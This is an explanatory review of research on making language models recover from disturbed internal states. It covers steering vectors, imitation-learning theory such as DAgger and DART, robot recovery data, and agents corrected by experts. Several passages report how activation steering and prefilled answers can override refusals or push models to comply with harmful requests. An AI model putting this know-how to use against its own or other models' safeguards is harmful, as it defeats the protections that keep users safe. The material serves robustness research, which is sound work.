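# Training language models to recover coherent behaviour from perturbed internal states

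## What a perturbed internal state is and what recovery would mean

For every piece of text a language model reads or produces, it computes lists of numbers called activations, and it uses the last of these lists to choose the next word. The activations are the model's internal state. A perturbation is a change to them from outside the normal computation, such as random noise or a fixed vector that an experimenter adds partway through. Ordinary training never includes perturbed states, because the model computes every activation from the training text. Its behaviour in those states therefore depends on how its layers happen to generalise.

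Researchers who study recovery want to know whether a model becomes more robust if developers expose it to disturbed states during training and teach it to return from them to good behaviour. "Robust" can mean that the model stays fluent and on task, or that it keeps its values, such as honesty and refusal to help with harm. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

Perturbed states also arise outside laboratories. Anyone who holds the weights of an open model can tamper with its activations. Rounding weights to save memory shifts the activations slightly. Long conversations can make a model's persona drift, and errors compound because a model reads its own earlier mistakes as it continues writing. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes several such weaknesses to developers adding alignment in roughly the last 1% of training tokens, on top of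 a system built to continue text, so a strong enough context can override the alignment.

### From tokens to a residual stream

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the architecture by following one token, a word or part of a word, through the network. The model first replaces the token with a vector, its embedding, which carries general information about the token and its position but nothing about the words around it. The vector passes through a stack of blocks. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model common in this research, has 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each block contains an attention layer, which fetches information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that processes each token separately. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary,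 turns the scores into probabilities and samples the next token.

No part of a block replaces the vector that reaches it. Each part reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. With h₀ for the embedding and Δᵢ for what the i-th part adds, the stream after n parts is

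h = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

and every token position has a stream of its own. Whatever enters this sum stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads do exactly that, but nothing in the design guarantees it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) accordingly splits the effect of an added vector on the output scores in two: the vector itself, which rides the sum to the end, and everything that later layers do in response.

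Attention links the streams. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from every token's stream. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more of that key's value it adds to the current token's stream. Earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores their keys and values instead of recomputing them.

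Through this store, a disturbance to one token can affect later tokens. Suppose we add a vector to one token's stream after layer 14. Every later layer then receives an altered input for that token and stores altered keys and values. The next token's processing is unaffected through layer 14, but from layer 15 upwards its attention draws on the altered store. If the disturbance also changed the word the model picked, the wrong word becomes the next input and affects every layer. These effects remain after the disturbance is switched off.

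Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe the same spread up through layers and forward through tokens, and warn that repeated additions can accumulate until the text degrades. Their own method changes the stored keys and values once, at one prompt position, before the answer begins. This single edit raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 74.3% to 79.3%, but lowered it by about one percentage point on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K.

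### Kinds of disturbance, and their size

The basic perturbation is

h′ = h + αv

where v is a steering vector, a direction that pushes the model towards some concept or behaviour, and α is the steering strength. The usual recipe for v runs the model on examples that show a behaviour and on matched examples that show its opposite, and takes the average difference between the activations. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, builds vectors this way for seven behaviours, among them refusal and sycophancy. Other researchers take v from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into a large set of directions, ideally one per concept. Anthropic's researchers found a Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet like this. When they fixed it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

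A value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the length of h. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that the average length of the residual stream at the steered layer is about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. If v has length 1 and α is 10, the added vector is 29% as long as h in Llama, 1.3% in Gemma and 0.6% in Qwen. If v is also perpendicular to h, as a random direction very nearly is in thousands of dimensions, the addition turns the state by about 16 degrees and lengthens it by 4% in Llama, but turns it by only a third of a degree in Qwen.

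Comparing models therefore requires the relative strength, η = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖, which Raj reports alongside α. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescales the vector at every token so that α equals η.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that handles images and text, helps show what counts as a large fraction. The average difference between the model's states for threatening and neutral scenes had a length of 33 to 59, in streams of length 244 to 391, so a real difference in content moved the state by about a seventh of its length. An added vector as long as h would be about seven times bigger, and the study predicts that it would produce degenerate text.

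*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) stayed at 9 to 14% in a Qwen model with weights rounded to four bits. The paper reports a stream length of about 430 in that model, against about 50 in models at 16-bit precision, and attributes the gap to the rounding, though lengths differ so much between models that rounding may not explain all of it. It also reports that 94% of the steered numbers lay within three standard deviations of their normal range at the top strength. This is only mildly reassuring, because each number can look ordinary while the combination is one that no text produces. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with the same means and covariances as natural ones. They could still distinguish the two almost perfectly at the best layers by how the next block stretched or shrank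 the space around them.

Four other disturbances recur in the experiments.

Random noise replaces αv with a vector that has no meaning, often of the same length as a steering vector so that it can serve as a control. The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related directions in Qwen at once and compared the result with random vectors that distorted the stream equally. Placeholder text, such as a recipe with its ingredients missing, appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the directions suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with the random vectors.

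Removing a direction subtracts whatever part of the state lies along it. For a direction v of length 1,

h′ = h − (h · v)v

so that later layers can no longer read anything from v.

To find a worst-case perturbation, an algorithm searches among all changes δ no longer than some limit ε for the one that makes the wanted answer least likely. Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well despite such changes.

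The last kind of perturbation changes the text instead of editing the activations directly. A prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's answer or reasoning for the model to continue, such as the opening of a harmful answer or a wrong step in a calculation. According to Castillo and colleagues, this works because a model has to infer from the context what sort of text it is in, so whoever writes the context controls the inference. A prefilled state may be rare, but the model still computes it from text, whereas a state steered by adding vectors to the activations may not correspond to any text. Training on bad text might therefore not help the model recover from added vectors, and only an experiment that trains on one and tests on the other can settle this.

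### Three things that go by the name of recovery

Later layers may shrink a disturbance before it reaches the output. This effect, called damping, needs no special training. When Finlayson and colleagues fed artificial activations into the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations behaved more like natural ones with each further layer. But a disturbed state may end up in a different natural region from the one where it began. Finlayson and colleagues also found two basins, regions that draw in nearby states, along the refusal direction of Llama 3 8B Instruct. One held the states of refusals and the other those of compliant answers. Moving the activation of a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. A pull towards natural states can therefore presumably leave the model in the wrong natural state while its output remains fluent.

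A model may also make a mistake in its output and then correct it in writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while they steered its activations towards a direction for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation, although the steering was still on. A second language model, used as a judge, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The judge counts a new attempt only when the model explicitly signals a correction, so the method misses cases where the model returns to the subject without comment.

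A model can also resist a disturbance, meaning that it gives the right answer throughout. JacoDuToit trained *full_7b*, a modified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to do this by adding steering vectors during training and rewarding the model for reproducing the answers it gives when undisturbed. A related model, *aware-resistant-v1*, also names the injected concept before answering. Damping could explain resistance, but the disturbance might also survive to the last layer without changing the answer. Correct outputs alone cannot show which happened.

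### Coherence and value robustness

Coherence means staying fluent, consistent and on the task. Researchers measure it by accuracy on standard tests, or by having a judge model grade the answers. Value robustness means making the same choices about honesty and harm when the internal state is disturbed. Researchers usually measure it by the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or complies with, and by tests of truthfulness. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare 23 ways to steer a model and keep the two kinds of measure separate. They grade fluency and relevance to the instruction from 0 to 2 each, test knowledge and mathematics, and separately score jailbreaks, refusals, social bias and truthfulness.

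The coherence measures miss some kinds of damage. Raj selected steering strengths that only slightly reduced accuracy on three benchmarks, and found that some of them still damaged abilities those benchmarks didn't test. Automatic detectors of broken text check for loops and abnormal lengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found cases where such detectors registered no breakdown even though the variety of words had dropped to a third of normal.

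Incoherence can be mistaken for robust values, because a model that produces gibberish does not comply with anything. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) steered models towards specific wrong answers to factual questions. At the highest strength, 55% of the answers from the unmodified Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent, which limited how often it gave the targeted wrong answer. After training to detect steering, the model stayed fluent, and its rate of targeted wrong answers, averaged over all strengths, rose from 21% to 35%. When steered with a vector that pushed towards compliance, the trained model also complied with harmful requests 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength they tried.

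JacoDuToit sorts answers into correct, steered and other, which helps show whether a drop in steered answers reflects resistance to steering. When the strength rose from 1.0 to 1.6, the unmodified Qwen model's steered answers to factual questions fell from 81% to 66%, but its correct answers also fell, from 4% to none, and other answers rose from 15% to 34%.

### How training for recovery works

Nearly all of these experiments start from a finished model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Changing every weight is expensive, so many researchers train a low-rank adapter instead. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adds to it:

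W′ = W + BA

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses adapters of rank 4, so B has four columns and A has four rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, this means training 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An adapter can also be applied at partial strength by multiplying BA by a number between 0 and 1, which gives a model between the original and the trained one.

Training on mistakes raises an obvious problem. A model that learns from examples of error followed by correction may learn to make the error. Loss masking deals with this. In ordinary training the loss is the sum, over all tokens, of how improbable the model found each one. Masking gives every token a weight mₜ,

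L = − Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and sets the weight to 0 for tokens up to the end of the mistake and to 1 afterwards. The model still reads the mistake as context, but the loss rewards only the tokens that follow it. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic answers that wander off the subject, admit it and then answer properly, with a loss on the correction alone. With activations the mistake need not appear in the text at all: the trainer leaves the disturbance switched on and uses the undisturbed answer as the target.

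Fine-tuning can harm a model's behaviour even when its internal state is unperturbed. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that training models to detect steering cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.8% to 13.0%, and raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% even without steering. A fair test of recovery training has to measure unperturbed behaviour before and after training, and ideally compares the result with a model fine-tuned for equally long on ordinary examples.

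## Theory and robot experiments on errors that compound

Robotics researchers studied recovery from errors long before anyone studied it in language models. The simplest way to teach a robot a task is behaviour cloning. An expert performs the task, and engineers train a policy to predict the expert's action in every recorded state. A policy is a function from what the robot observes to what it does next. Pretraining a language model on human text is also behaviour cloning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

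Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, explains how cloning fails in a driving video game. A linear predictor learns to predict steering angles from screenshots of a person's laps. Its error on unseen images from those laps is low, yet it drives off the road. Eventually it steers a little differently from the person, the car leaves the middle of the road, and the next image looks unlike most of the training data. This makes another error more likely, which takes the car further out. More laps from the same driver do not help, because a good driver is rarely at the edge of the road.

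### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's average error rate in the states that the expert visits. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the total loss from errors can grow with T². For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the argument has four steps.

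1. Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would have done. It is therefore still in the expert's states, where ε applies.
2. If the chance of a mistake at step t is εₜ, the chance of at least one mistake in the whole run is no more than ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T, which equals Tε.
3. After a mistake the learner may be in states that the demonstrations never covered. Its error rate there could be anything, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of up to T.
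4. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its greatest cost gives

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a run.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the learner can make 100 more mistakes than the expert, which means it errs at every step. If errors did not affect later steps, the same error rate would produce one mistake per run. The worst case can occur with a learner that always errs at the first step but would get the other 99 right if it were still in the expert's states. Its average error is 1%, but if it never returns to those states, it gets all 100 steps wrong.

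Evenly spread errors do less harm because a mistake at step t can spoil only the remaining steps, so the total is at most εT(T+1)/2, or about 50 mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The formula for that example gives about 29 mistakes for the same ε and T, which is far below the worst case but 29 times the number that independent errors would produce.

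### What changes when mistakes are recoverable

The pessimism comes from step 3, which treats every mistake as final. Ross and colleagues replaced that assumption with a bound, u, on how much one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They also measured ε in the states the learner itself reaches.

Their proof compares a series of mixed runs, in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. With t = 0 the expert does everything, and with t = T the learner does. Two neighbouring runs in the series differ in a single action. Their costs therefore differ by at most u times the chance that the learner's action at that step is wrong. Adding up all T differences gives

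J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 5, the extra cost is at most 5 instead of 100.

This gain depends on mistakes being recoverable. A good driver can steer a kart back from the edge of the track in a few steps, so u is small. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, as when a robot knocks a glass off a table, u is about as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. Training the learner cannot change u, which depends only on the task and on how well the expert can repair a mistake.

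The two bounds also use different error rates. The second uses the error rate in states the learner itself reaches, including unusual ones where the right action may be harder to predict. If ε in the learner's states is 5% instead of 1%, the second bound rises from 5 to 25, and at 20% it is no longer lower than the first.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's states

For the learner to make few errors in the states it reaches, someone has to supply the right actions for those states. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), does this in a loop. The engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They then let this policy control the system, and for every state it reaches, the expert records what they would have done. In the basic version, the learner stays in control, so it goes on to the states its mistakes lead to. The engineers add the new pairs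 of states and expert actions to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set and repeat. At the end, they keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies the uTε bound, up to a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. If no policy of the chosen kind can handle both the normal and the strange states, ε stays high and the guarantee is weak.

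Bagnell reports that in the racing game Super Tux Kart, a kart trained by plain cloning fell off the track three to four times per lap, however much data it had. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds, and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues used a planning program as the expert. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get unstuck. The player trained with DAgger reached those positions, received labels for them and learned to escape. It travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

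The third test was closer to language. A program read handwritten words one character at a time, using its previous guess to help with the next. Reading each character separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous character as input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain is small, presumably because the image of each character carries most of the information, so a wrong guess has little effect on later ones.

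### DART: putting the errors into the demonstrations

DAgger is demanding in practice because people find it tedious to label actions, a physical robot may visit dangerous states while it is still learning, and each round requires new training. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead keeps the expert in control and adds random noise to the expert's commands while that person or program demonstrates the task. The robot drifts, and the expert has to bring it back. The training data pair each state with the command the expert intended, without the noise, so they contain corrections but do not teach the robot to drift.

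The noise should resemble the mistakes the robot will make later. DART estimates them by training a first policy and comparing it with the demonstrator. If eₜ is the difference between their commands at step t, the covariance of the noise is the average of

eₜeₜᵀ

over the recorded steps. This matches the size of the errors in each joint and also which joints tend to err together. The engineers then scale the result to a guess of how wrong the final policy will be.

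Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking and running bodies, with a trained neural network as the demonstrator. DART performed as well as DAgger on all four, while plain cloning did worse on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. It lowered the demonstrator's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas DAgger ran policies whose reward was 80% lower than the demonstrator's. Noise that was equally strong in every direction, rather than fitted to the learner's errors, performed poorly.

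In the physical experiment, a Toyota robot had to push objects aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Four people each gave ten demonstrations without noise and then thirty more under each of three conditions. Cloning without noise succeeded in 49% of trials. Success rose to 79% with noise scaled to three times the error measured after the first ten demonstrations, and to 72% with noise scaled to six times that error. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the demonstrators. The seven-point gap could also be chance, since there were only four demonstrators.

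The theory behind DART is weaker than these results. Laskey and colleagues prove that noise brings the demonstrator's runs closer to the learner's in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Without noise, this divergence is infinite whenever the learner does something the demonstrator never would, and any Gaussian noise that reaches all directions makes it finite. The proof therefore applies equally to well and badly chosen noise, and only the experiments show that the choice matters.

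### When plain cloning is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can work better on long tasks than researchers had inferred from the T² bound for more than a decade. The paper analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action.

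Their analysis counts whole runs instead of single steps. Let ρ be the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. The extra cost is at most ρT. For an expert who acts deterministically, they prove that ρ is at most of order

log|Π| / n

where n is the number of complete demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies the learner chooses among. T does not appear, so the cost grows in proportion to T and not T². In the running example, enough demonstrations to bring ρ down to 5% would limit the cost to 5, the same as DAgger's bound, without any corrections from the expert.

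This does not contradict the older T² bound, which holds ε fixed while T grows. A longer demonstration contains more training examples, and if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, all of those examples help to fit them, so the error per step can fall as T grows. In the example, a 5% chance of departing somewhere in 100 steps is about 0.05% per step, and T²ε is again 5.

Foster and colleagues' result depends on several conditions, and language models meet only some of them. A transformer does use the same parameters at every position. The result also requires that the learner be able to represent the expert's policy. If even the best available policy errs at some fixed rate, ordinary classification-based cloning can again fall short of the expert by T² times that rate. The result also assumes a deterministic expert, and people do not write deterministically. For a random expert,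 they prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² when every step carries a reward. It grows only with T if no single action changes the expected total reward by much, so recoverability matters here too.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make behaviour cloning noticeably worse. Errors did increase with length in a simple language task, where a transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute the increase to the more complex policy that longer sequences require.

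They also identify a benefit of corrections that is unrelated to length. In a constructed two-step task, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern that takes many demonstrations to copy, but the right response at the second step is simple, whatever happened at the first. A learner that can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches can do the first step badly, repair it at the second and match the expert's reward after a few episodes. The example is artificial, but it gives a reason to train on recovery even when a model has plenty of ordinary data, because repairing a mistake may be easier to learn than avoiding it.

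### Why continuous actions are harder

All the bounds so far depend on the learner often choosing exactly the expert's action. This makes sense for tokens or game buttons, but not for a steering angle. A learner can come within a thousandth of a degree and still never match the angle exactly. If each step is scored as right or wrong, every step is a mistake, so ε is 1 and the bounds are useless.

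Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured errors by distance instead and found that they can grow exponentially. Their result holds even for systems that seem safe. The physics is smooth and stable, so the effect of any single push dies away, and it remains stable while the expert is in control. They construct a family of such tasks in which any smooth, deterministic policy, however an algorithm learned it from the demonstrations, can suffer an error at least proportional to

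1.05ᵀ × (the error achievable on the expert's own states)

up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy may vary. The factor is about 130 for T = 100 and over 17,000 for T = 200.

The proof uses two systems, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell them apart. Each has its own expert, whose actions keep that system stable but would destabilise the other. Any policy that imitates well must therefore destabilise one of the two systems, where small errors then multiply. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, learned policies eventually did worse than random commands or no commands.

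Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid the compounding in their construction. A policy can commit to several actions at once, or its randomness can vary with the state. Plain cloning also has only limited compounding if the expert's actions keep the system stable and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. This gives DART a firmer justification than its original theory, because its noise spreads out the data and the expert's corrections show the learner how to return to the path. But if the system is unstable without the expert and the demonstrations are not spread out, no algorithm that only watches the expert can avoid exponential error growth in every case.

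### Recovery data on recent robots

Recent robot experiments support the view that ordinary demonstrations contain too few recoveries. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1% of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes. Their method adds recoveries by having a person watch the robot and take over when failure looks imminent. The person first moves the robot back to a familiar state, even if this undoes some progress, and then completes the current part of the task, which ends the episode. From these episodes, only the person's actions enter the training data, which also include runs that the robot finished unaided. Leaving out the robot's failed attempt serves the same purpose as loss masking in language models.

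The first phase is based on the idea that going back is easier than going forward. The robot can start again with the shirt in many different positions, but it has to insert the hanger into the collar precisely. Going back also lets the robot retry a stage. Suppose each of five stages succeeds 60% of the time. The robot has an 8% chance of completing all five at the first attempt. If it can retreat reliably and make up to three independent attempts at each stage, the chance is 72%.

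Trained on five hours of data, the robot hung a shirt successfully in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system from another group reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations. The robots and set-ups differed, so the ratio of hours is only a rough measure of relative data efficiency. In a direct comparison on the same robot and task, Hu and colleagues report that their method was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations. It also beat HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person decides when to take over but need not first return the robot to a familiar state.

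Hu and colleagues found that policies that recovered more often also succeeded more often, and compared this to language models that do better when they backtrack in long chains of reasoning. The comparison is suggestive, but the policies came from successive rounds of training, and later ones had also seen more data of every kind. The correlation therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from recovering.

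Like DART, *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) addresses how much noise to use, but the expert does not have to work under that noise. The method starts from recordings of the expert rescuing the robot. Software shifts the recorded states by random amounts and computes a smooth path from each new state back to the expert's path. It sets the size of the shifts by measuring how widely the policy's predicted actions scatter and how far from the expert's path the policy settles when the software gently pulls it towards that path.

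The experiments tested the calibrated method only in simulation, with a planning program as the expert. On a flat robot arm that had to reach through obstacles, cloning succeeded in 68.0% of trials. Over five rounds, HG-DAgger's success rate rose from 79.9% to 87.3% and the calibrated method's rose from 82.0% to 89.3%, an average advantage of 2.8 points. The calibrated method did about as well as the best fixed noise level, which an engineer could find only by trying several. On a more realistic task with camera images, it reached 68.8% after one round, against 57.4% for HG-DAgger. The gap narrowed to about five points after the second round, and each figure had a standard error of four to five points.

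The best amount of noise also fell during training. Wang and Kantor found that it was 8 to 16 times the arm's typical step in the first round and 2 to 4 times by the fourth. Strong noise helped the policy while it was weak but held it back once it had improved. If this carries over to language models, disturbing a model at a fixed strength may be wrong for much of training.

### Text as the state

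These results apply fairly directly to a language model's text. The tokens are discrete, each one becomes part of the next state, and the model's own mistakes lead it into unusual states. An expert can also read what the model has written and continue it correctly, which is how researchers have adapted DAgger to language agents. Like DROID, published text probably contains few recoveries, because writers usually remove their mistakes before publishing.

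The value of u varies greatly between tasks. A model that makes a wrong step in a calculation can retract it two lines later, and if only the final answer counts, the mistake has just added a few tokens. If the model has deleted a user's files or finished writing instructions for a weapon, an apology does not undo the harm. A model can therefore recover from many failures of coherence, but it can often recover from failures of values only if it stops early. Training on late corrections could help a lot with failures of coherence but do little about failures of values.

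### Activations as the state

The theory fits much less well if the state is the model's activations. DAgger finds unusual states by letting the learner run, but running an undisturbed model never adds a steering vector to its activations, so the trainer has to inject the disturbance, as in DART. DART draws new noise with an average of zero at every step and fits it to the learner's own errors. A steering vector instead pushes in the same direction at every token and need not resemble any error the model would make. A model that learns to cancel random noise in its activations may therefore not have learned to resist a steady push.

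The definition of u also assumes that the disturbance ends when the expert takes over. If the steering stays on, the model has to produce the right output from abnormal activations, because even if it returned to normal ones, the steering would push it away again at the next token.

The exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found may not apply to language models, even though their activations are continuous. The proof depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions, but someone who trains a language model has all its weights and can calculate how a change in one layer affects the output. Sampling also interrupts the growth, because a disturbance too small to change the chosen token can reach later tokens only through the stored keys and values. Measurements are therefore needed to determine whether disturbances grow or shrink inside a language model.

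No expert can tell what the 4,096 numbers in a residual stream should be. The undisturbed model's activations or next-token probabilities on the same text can serve as the training target instead. These cost far less than labels from a human expert and are available at every token, for any disturbance the trainer chooses. But they are only as good as the original model, so training on them can preserve that model's values but not improve them.

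The clean run also stops being a good guide once the disturbance has changed the text. When McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama from probability to body positions, for example, a clean run from the original question would have had no digression to retract, and a clean run from text that included the digression might have continued it. Neither would necessarily show the model admitting the mistake and returning to the question. To teach that, the trainer needs examples of written recovery, such as McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic corrections.

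## Training language models to recover from their own mistakes

Language models learn to predict the next word of text that people wrote, but when they generate text, they have to continue their own output. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality exposure bias, because training has exposed the model only to human text. The strong version of the claim is that errors accumulate, as they do when a driving model trained to imitate people drifts off the road. Many researchers accepted this and designed replacements for next-word training, but few measured the size of the effect.

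He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, measured it by changing the text that a model continues. If a model's own errors mislead it, it should write better after a human passage than after one of its own. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles, had it continue both kinds of passage and calculated the ratio

(score after human text) / (score after the model's own text)

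for several automatic measures of quality and variety. The ratio was about 1.01 or less, and it did not clearly rise as the passages grew from 20 to 60 words. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in how well the continuation fitted its context, again with no clear growth.

The model also coped with text much worse than its own. Shuffling the words of a 60-word human passage lowered the quality of the model's continuation by about 10% on one measure, and this loss shrank as the model wrote more. After a scrambled passage about an air force officer, for example, it wrote orderly sentences about who replaced him in 1942. He et al. called this self-recovery and suggested that it might prevent errors from accumulating.

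The test is easy to pass, however. They point out that a model that ignored its context entirely would pass, and the continuations they scored were only 20 words long. The model also had no task to fail, so it could invent a fact about the officer and still be counted as writing good prose. An agent that has edited the wrong file has to notice and undo the edit. Self-recovery in this test shows that a model can return to fluent text, but doesn't show whether it can resume a task.

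### Letting a model delete its mistakes

In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) treated text generation as imitation learning, as earlier researchers had done, and also let the model delete tokens it had written. They saw that the usual training loss covers only human text, so it does not constrain what the model does once its output departs from that text. They therefore replaced it with a loss that also uses sequences the model generates and penalises departures from human text more heavily.

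The second problem is that a wrong token may have no sensible continuation. Cundy and Ermon added a backspace action that deletes the last token along with its stored keys and values, so the mistake can no longer influence later tokens. They trained the model to use this action by inserting random tokens into human text, each followed by a backspace. As in DART, the training target at the point of the error remained the correct action.

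The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 5,000 arithmetic questions in various number bases. The new method gave more correct answers than ordinary training. Inserting wrong digits, which resemble real mistakes, helped both the new method and plain cloning. Inserting random tokens from the whole vocabulary helped only the new method, presumably by teaching the model how backspace works. When the researchers started the model's answers with wrong digits, it deleted them in all four published examples, though it did not always reach the right answer afterwards.

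A test on web text suggests that the ability to delete did not by itself improve the output. MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, was 0.85 after ordinary training, 0.84 after ordinary training with backspace, and 0.91 with backspace and the new loss. The gain therefore depended on the new loss, but Cundy and Ermon did not test that loss without backspace on this text, so it is unclear whether deleting mistakes also contributed.

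### Handing over to an expert partway

Mistakes matter more when a model acts as an agent, because its actions change the files or web pages it has to work with next. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far such an agent drifts from the expert it imitates. They studied two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, already trained on recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing software bugs. Each model worked on the same ten bugs 50 times. They used a text-embedding model to convert each run's history up to each turn into a vector, then compared the means and spreads of the students' vectors with the expert's.

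The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing more slowly. The distance between the expert's own runs stayed low, so the growth was not just the natural spread of long runs. Lauffer notes in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that a student can also drift without making an outright mistake, because merely taking a different approach leads it to states that the expert never visited.

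DAgger would query the expert for one action in each of those states. This is awkward for a language model because the expert has to reread the whole history each time, and a single action doesn't produce a finished program to test. Lauffer and colleagues instead let the student start and hand over to the expert once, at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert receives the student's history in its own format, without being told that another model produced it, and works until the end. In one example, the student searches for a bug for 29 turns without finding it, and then the expert finds and fixes it.

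The researchers kept only runs that passed all the software's tests and had no long repetitive stretches, and they calculated the loss only on the expert's turns. They trained the 32B student on different mixtures of runs, then evaluated it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from GitHub.

| Additional training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert runs | 34.4% |
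| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 handover runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 handover runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |

The amount of data cannot explain this result, because 1,922 mixed runs did better than 3,000 expert runs, and the handover runs contain fewer expert turns to learn from. The selection of problems may have helped, because runs that the student finishes before the handover drop out, which probably leaves a larger share of problems it finds difficult.

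It is less certain that the student learned to recover from mistakes. The handover turn is random, so the student may have been doing well when the expert took over. If practice at recovering were the main benefit, later handovers should help more, since they follow more drift. Lauffer and colleagues compared three equally large sets of runs and found success rates of 31.0% for handovers up to turn 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. Success rose with later handovers, as this explanation predicts, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is eight tasks out of 500.

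Masking mattered much more for the larger student. When the researchers also trained it on its own turns, its success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, barely above its starting score. The smaller student, tested on a different set of tasks, scored 17% with or without masking. Filtering out repetitive runs also helped the larger student, even though those runs had passed the tests. Without the filter, it reached only 36.4%, although the filter had removed less than 4% of its runs.

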